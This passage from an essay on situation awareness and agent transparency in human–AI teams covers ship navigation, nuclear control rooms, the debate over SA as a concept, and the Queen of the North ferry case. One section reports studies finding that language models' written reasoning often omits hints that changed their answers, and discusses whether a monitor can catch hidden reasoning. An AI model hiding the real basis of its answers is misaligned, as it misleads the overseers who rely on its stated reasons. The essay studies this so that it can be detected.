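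The results for ship navigation are more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. They compared four levels of transparency in simple and complex traffic. More transparency improved SA without raising workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but transparency cancelled out this effect. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included the reasons for them.

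The display's design may have contributed to this result. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the project team observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed, then developed the interface in workshops with five. An improvised display with the same amount of information might not work as well.

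The navigators and the nuclear operators were all professionals, so a lack of expertise cannot explain why the benefits disappeared in the third nuclear experiment.

### Why do the results differ?

Reviews have not settled whether transparency helps. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues was favourable to it, but an earlier review by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, which covered five experiments, found the evidence incomplete or inconclusive, according to van de Merwe and colleagues. The experiments are hard to combine because experimenters mean different things by "more transparency". In one squad-robot experiment, SAT Level 2 added a map of hazards. In the other, it added the robot's main motive, such as saving time. Wright and colleagues counted the age of a report as a further step in transparency, although it gave participants little usable information.

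What the display contains therefore matters more than how many SAT levels it covers. Wright's experiment is the clearest evidence, because one short addition helped and another did harm on the same task. It is also evidence against a simple explanation based on clutter, since the additions were only a few words and participants did not report a significantly higher workload. The nuclear experiments make clutter, or at least divided attention, a more plausible explanation when displays are large.

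Time pressure probably matters too, but these experiments provide limited evidence about it. Wright's participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which the simulation paused until they decided. Spending an extra 30 seconds reading reasons would matter little to a navigator with 12 minutes before a collision, but it could matter a great deal to a pilot with one minute, even if the pilot ended up understanding the aircraft better.

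One way to save time is to show reasons only when people want them. Jose and colleagues tested explanations that compare a ship's proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, such as turning the other way. Four experienced marine officers watched recorded traffic situations, which they could pause and rewind. They generally found the comparisons useful, but one said that in a simple encounter the route on the map was explanation enough. The officers also disagreed about when explanations should appear. The study is a source of design ideas, but it had only four participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show that the designs improve decisions.

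In one situation with several ships, three of the four officers rejected the system's proposal. They wanted to agree with the other crews on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. Explaining the system's reasons better would not have solved this, because the system could not make such an agreement. This supports the two-way version of the SAT model, in which people can supply information or change the plan.

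### Are the displayed reasons the real ones?

A reason on a screen can mislead people if it played no part in the agent's decision. The designers of Jose's ship system could calculate reasons directly from the decision. The system gives each possible route penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaking the rules and leaving the planned course, then chooses the route with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it picks the penalty on which the chosen route has the biggest advantage over the alternative.

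Suppose turning has a penalty of 5 for collision risk and 20 for leaving the course, while going straight on has penalties of 80 and 0. The system chooses turning because its total is 25 rather than 80, and the display gives the lower collision risk as the reason. That reason did affect the choice, but it is selective because the display does not mention that going straight on would keep the ship on course. It can also be factually wrong if the radar has given the system a false position for the other ship.

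Agents built on language models are harder to check because nothing guarantees that a model's written explanation describes the process that produced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, an operator reading the reasoning would usually have seen an argument for the answer with no sign that the hint had prompted it.

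Both models are now old, and hints in multiple-choice questions are a special case, because a model can use a hint without writing anything about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. They found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor on such tasks. An agent's stated reasons may therefore be more reliable for a long, difficult plan than for a quick recommendation.

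An unfaithful reason can still help an operator make a single decision. If an agent recommends avoiding a road because of fog, the operator can check for fog, whatever actually led to the recommendation. The reason does harm when the operator later uses it to predict what the agent will do. An operator who wrongly believes that the agent responds to fog will trust it on the next foggy road without good grounds.

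Designers can test for this by changing the supposed cause. If a display gives another ship as the reason for a turn, they can rerun the simulation without that ship. If the system still turns, the other ship was not necessary for the decision, and the display should not have presented it as the explanation.

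## Human–AI teams and the dispute over whose awareness counts

In most of the transparency experiments, one person responded to an agent or watched it. Endsley's later work treats the agent as a member of a team. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) divides what people need to know into taskwork SA, agent SA and teamwork SA. On the ship, taskwork SA includes knowing where the other ship is, agent SA includes knowing whether the collision-avoidance system has detected it, and teamwork SA includes knowing who is supposed to order the turn. A navigator who sees the danger and knows that the system has detected it can still cause a collision by wrongly assuming that the system will turn without approval.

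### Team SA and shared SA

The National Academies report on human–AI teaming takes its definitions from earlier work by Endsley, who chaired the committee that wrote it. Team SA is the degree to which every member of a team has the SA that their own responsibilities require. If the lookout has seen another ship but the navigator has not, team SA is poor, because the navigator is the one who has to act. Shared SA is the degree to which teammates agree on what they both need to know. The navigator doesn't need the engineer's oil temperature reading, but both should know that the ship is about to slow down.

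High agreement can be misleading when one teammate gets all their information from the other. Suppose an experimenter freezes the simulation, asks the navigator about ten facts, and checks what the system had recorded about each. The invented results below are for two navigators, one who uses the radar and the lookout's reports and one who relies on the system's display.

| Answers to ten questions | Navigator uses radar and lookout | Navigator relies on system's display |
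|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7 | 7 |
| Only the navigator right | 2 | 0 |
| Only the system right | 1 | 0 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 0 | 3 |
| **Agreement** | **70%** | **100%** |

Some difference between a person's picture of the situation and the AI system's is worth keeping for oversight, because each disagreement is a chance to find an error. The navigator who relies on the display agrees with the system about everything but has no way to notice the three mistakes they share, while the other navigator disagrees with the system three times. The National Academies committee treats such mismatches mainly as a problem. Because people and AI systems have different sensors and interpret information differently, the committee recommends displays that bring their pictures into line.

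### Models of the task, the teammate and oneself

The committee wants both people and AI systems to keep three models up to date. The examples are invented.

| Model | What the navigator should know | What the system should represent |
|---|---|---|
| Task environment | The system is steering, and plans to pass behind the other ship. | The navigator has approved the plan. |
| Teammate | The system is unreliable in this heavy rain. | The navigator is busy on the radio. |
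| Self | "I am tired and reacting slowly." | The radar signal is poor, so the other ship's position is uncertain. |

The division of work between person and machine used to be fixed, so people could learn it once as part of a mental model. If tasks pass back and forth during a voyage, people must keep track of the division as it changes, so the committee counts it as part of SA.

The committee cites studies in which team SA and shared SA predicted how well teams performed, but the models behind that research describe teams of people. The committee lists as open questions how much shared SA a person needs with an AI system and whether a system coordinates better when it keeps a model of its human teammate. It also hopes that a system with a model of its own limits could alert people when they need to step in. Such alerts would help when radar is poor, but not in the original example, where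 the system had not registered the other ship and so would not have reported a problem.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI. An interview in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* explains the five ironies. First, AI is not very intelligent. Second, people nevertheless struggle to understand it, and their understanding goes out of date as developers retrain it. Third, people find it hard to compensate for AI's limitations, partly because they stop paying attention when it works well. Fourth, as AI improves, its remaining faults and biases become harder to spot. Fifth, the more general its abilities, the harder it is to judge when to trust it.

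The claim about intelligence no longer fits the best AI systems. Endsley said in the interview that AI has no common sense, only recognises statistical patterns, and has trouble with anything outside its training data, but AI systems have since solved problems that no person had solved. The other ironies do not depend on that claim. The one about hidden faults becomes more important as AI improves, for much the same reason as the automation conundrum. Endsley's example is an image generator that usually shows doctors as men. That is easy to notice, but a bias that affects one answer in a thousand could go unnoticed for years.

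*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on inspection with unmanned vehicles in which SA fell by about 20% as workload rose. Giving a bored operator more agents to supervise may therefore replace boredom with high workload as the cause of low SA.

### Is "lost awareness" a circular explanation?

Much of the criticism of SA comes from cognitive systems engineering (CSE), which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out in 1983. CSE studies people and their tools as one system, called a joint cognitive system. But the best-known logical objection to SA does not depend on CSE.

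Suppose the two ships collide and an investigator concludes that the navigator had lost SA. If the only evidence for that loss is the collision, the explanation is circular and adds nothing to the fact that the ships collided.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned of this circular reasoning. He thought SA was useful as a description because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings interact and invites research into how design affects performance. But he called it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when it is treated as a cause. Billings gave the same warning in the conference proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, adding that nobody can measure an abstraction. However, he said researchers can evaluate an operator's awareness of the relevant parts of a situation, which is close to what SAGAT does. His objection applies more to explaining errors by lost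 SA than to asking people what they know.

Scoring SA before a failure does avoid the circularity, because the experimenter can record a SAGAT score without knowing what the navigator will do next. Endsley and Kiris likewise used separate measures for what people knew and how quickly they decided, so the link they reported was not guaranteed. The weak correlations between SA and performance described earlier also support this point, since the two would match almost perfectly if researchers were simply inferring SA from performance.

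That does not show that low SA causes poor performance. An experimenter could test whether it does by randomly choosing which navigators learn that the system has missed the other ship, and checking whether they turn sooner than the others.

It is also hard to score SA in advance outside a simulator. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley (2025), looked for signs of SA in the brain while people performed a complex task and monitored automation. The researchers recorded electrical activity from 29 people and changes in blood oxygen from 24. If such a measure proved valid, researchers could use it during real work, which they cannot freeze.

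An investigator who attributes an accident to "loss of SA" usually has no SA score, but can still avoid circular reasoning by making a specific claim and finding separate evidence for it. For example, a voice recording might include the navigator saying, a minute before the collision, that the system was about to turn. That would be evidence of a false belief that doesn't depend on the collision itself. But once the false belief is established, "loss of SA" adds little to the explanation.

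### Are SA and complacency folk models?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader criticism of folk models, which are common-sense explanations that pass for scientific ones. Their main example was complacency, but critics apply the same three charges to SA.

Critics say that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. "The navigator was complacent" sounds more scientific than "the navigator did not look", but may mean no more. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure SA, workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish all three from performance. For SA, this is a good reply when someone has measured it, as in the SAGAT example, where nine questions identified exactly what the navigator did not know. The criticism still applies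 to accident reports that cite only "loss of SA".

Dekker and Hollnagel also say that folk models resist falsification, meaning that no result could prove them wrong. Parasuraman and his colleagues rejected this, and many narrower claims about SA are clearly testable. For example, the claim that more automation lowers SA failed in some of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues examined. Endsley's general model is much harder to refute, because it fits both strong and weak links between awareness and results. Researchers could reduce the problem by saying in advance which knowledge should affect which action. They might predict that navigators who know the system has missed the other ship will turn at least a minute sooner. If the navigators don't, the prediction is wrong, and researchers can't save it by choosing a different question afterwards.

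The remaining charge is that people apply folk models beyond the situations they were meant to cover. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed to a large body of experiments, but critics answered that researchers who accept a popular model design studies in its terms and so produce evidence for it. This reply is too sweeping, because such studies can still produce unwelcome results, as the weak correlations did. The charge is stronger when someone applies the concept to new work, such as reviewing finished code, without testing it there.

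Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform. On the ship, they could record when the navigator checks the radar and when the turn begins. These actions are easier to observe than beliefs, but researchers cannot tell from them whether the navigator succeeded through understanding or through luck that will not last.

In *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed these and other criticisms and argued that they rest on misreadings of the 1995 model. Her defence is fair against people who use "loss of SA" as an all-purpose explanation, since the model separates awareness from decisions and actions, but the defence does not make the model easier to refute.

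### Is awareness in the head or in the system?

According to *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, psychologists place situation awareness (SA) in people's minds, engineers place it in the objects people use, and systems ergonomists place it in the interaction between the two. The systems view is called distributed SA. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton et al. did not dismiss individual SA, but argued that researchers cannot understand a system by studying each person separately and adding up the results.

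On the ship, the radar shows the range, the navigator knows which ship has to give way, and the collision-avoidance system holds the planned course, so no single person or device has all the information. An analyst of distributed SA would examine how information moves between them, and might find that the system could not show the navigator which ships it was tracking. Testing the navigator alone would reveal the missing knowledge, but not necessarily where it should have come from.

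Endsley objected that if SA belonged to the system, the system would have it whenever the necessary knowledge existed somewhere within it, even in a warning on a screen that nobody read. In her view, displays hold information, but an artifact could have SA only if it were a "cognizant and independent decision maker".

Critics from CSE replied that this misunderstands the systems view, which treats an unread warning as a failure of the working system because the information did not reach the person who needed it. They added that people think with tools, so an account limited to what is in the head leaves out part of the thinking. For example, a navigator who marks a chart to remember a turn is using the chart as part of her memory. Endsley accepts that such reminders are useful but does not count them as SA.

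In this example, both sides would recommend much the same repair: showing the navigator which ships the system is tracking. They differ more over what to measure. Endsley would ask the navigator questions, while a systems analyst would trace the messages. A designer has good reason to do both, because a message can arrive without anyone understanding it.

Some critics also object that SA treats the mind as a mirror of the world, whose accuracy an experimenter can check. This works well for the range to a ship, which has a true value, but less well for judgements that depend on people's goals. An experimenter who scored understanding against the collision rules would have marked most of the experienced officers in Jose's study wrong for having a different plan.

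### Can an AI teammate have situation awareness?

An AI agent that chooses a route and steers along it is an independent decision maker, at least within the limits its operators set. If "cognizant" means keeping an up-to-date representation of the situation and using it to decide, many agents are cognizant, and so is a simple program that tracks ships and picks the route with the lowest penalty. If it means conscious, there is no agreed test.

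The National Academies report says that both humans and AI systems will need "internal SA of the world, themselves, and others". It avoids the question of consciousness by explaining in a footnote that self-awareness in an AI means only that the system tracks its own performance and abilities. Endsley had earlier held that inanimate objects are not aware of anything. The two statements are compatible if "SA" means conscious knowledge for Endsley and a working model in the report, but an inanimate machine could then have SA in the report's sense.

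Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, say that machines are showing SA increasingly often. Endsley, in the Norwegian interview, said that AI has no SA that would support good decisions. If SA is defined functionally, experimenters could settle this for each agent and task. They could ask the agent the same questions as the navigator, score its answers against the simulator, then move the other ship and see whether both its answers and its route change. If the agent still answers correctly but does not change its route, it has information that it is not using.

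Even if an agent passes this test, a navigator who has to approve the turn still needs to know enough to judge it, under the definition of team SA. A systems analyst could reach the same conclusion by asking whether the navigator's approval would stop a bad turn.

### Who gets the blame?

Critics of SA also object on ethical grounds that "loss of SA" turns a failure of design or organisation into a personal fault. In 2015, some of them cited the case of Karl-Heinz Lilgert, an officer on the Canadian ferry *Queen of the North*. They wrote that he was in jail because prosecutors had successfully argued that he neglected a duty to maintain SA.

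Just after midnight on 22 March 2006, the ferry missed a planned turn and continued on autopilot at 17.5 knots. About 14 minutes and 4 nautical miles later, it struck Gil Island. Two of the 101 people on board died. Lilgert was the officer in charge, and the only other person on the bridge was a quartermaster with whom he had had an affair.

According to *R. v. Lilgert* (2013), a jury convicted Lilgert of criminal negligence causing death and the judge sentenced him to four years. The published summary of the sentencing describes a "dereliction of duty" but does not mention SA. It says that he failed to make a required course change, was distracted by personal matters, and did not properly use equipment that would have shown the ferry was off course. Lilgert denied having lost track of the ship. Global News' *Accused takes stand at ferry sinking trial* reported his testimony that he had delayed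 the turn to leave room for a tug and was monitoring the ferry's position, but the jury did not believe him.

The appeal courts let the conviction stand. Infonews.ca reported that the defence had complained, among other things, that the trial judge told jurors to consider what Lilgert should have been thinking about rather than what may have been in his mind. That resembles a duty to be aware, so the critics' description has some basis. But the test for negligence was how his conduct compared with a careful mariner's, and applying it did not require a theory from human factors. A witness may have used the term SA at the trial, but the published summary does not support the claim that the concept led to his imprisonment.

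The safety investigation covered factors that a verdict on one person can leave out. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M06W0052*, which does not assign fault, records that Lilgert had dimmed the electronic chart so that its light would not interfere with the lookout. When he finally ordered the quartermaster to switch from autopilot to hand-steering, she did not know how to work the switch. Professional Mariner reported that the Board blamed poor watchkeeping and a shortage of qualified officers on the bridge. Its chair said "the system failed that night". Unlike a prison sentence, these findings suggest changes that could protect other ferries, though they do not excuse 14 minutes of inattention.

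*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), written by supporters of distributed SA in reply to Dekker, argues that systems, not people, lose SA. This view directs attention to staffing and equipment but does not settle who is responsible. A court could accept that a ship's bridge was badly organised and still find that an officer neglected his job. An individual account of SA does not have to blame the operator either. Billings, for example, traced experts' repeated lapses to training and equipment. The same reasoning applies to people overseeing AI agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left most silent mistakes in place, so calling one reviewer careless would explain very little.

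In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the trouble starts with seeing people as unreliable parts of a system. Human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to make people's behaviour less variable. But designers cannot foresee every situation, so the system works only because people adapt. Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams whose new monitors did not suit their work. Before each heart operation, technicians relabelled the channels and rearranged the screen, and the teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. Enforcing the original settings would have made it harder for the teams to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers what gets in their way, with questions such as "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do".

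This usefully corrects the idea that an ideal overseer simply follows a checklist. A programmer who tries an odd combination of a charge and a refund may find a mistake that the required checks miss. But Lilgert also departed from procedure, and Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability has to stay within acceptable limits. If people set those limits only after seeing the outcome, the theory is as hard to falsify as the folk models that Hollnagel and Dekker criticised in 2004. To test it, researchers would have to record departures from procedure during ordinary work, before anyone knows the outcome, and count how many prevent harm and how many cause it.
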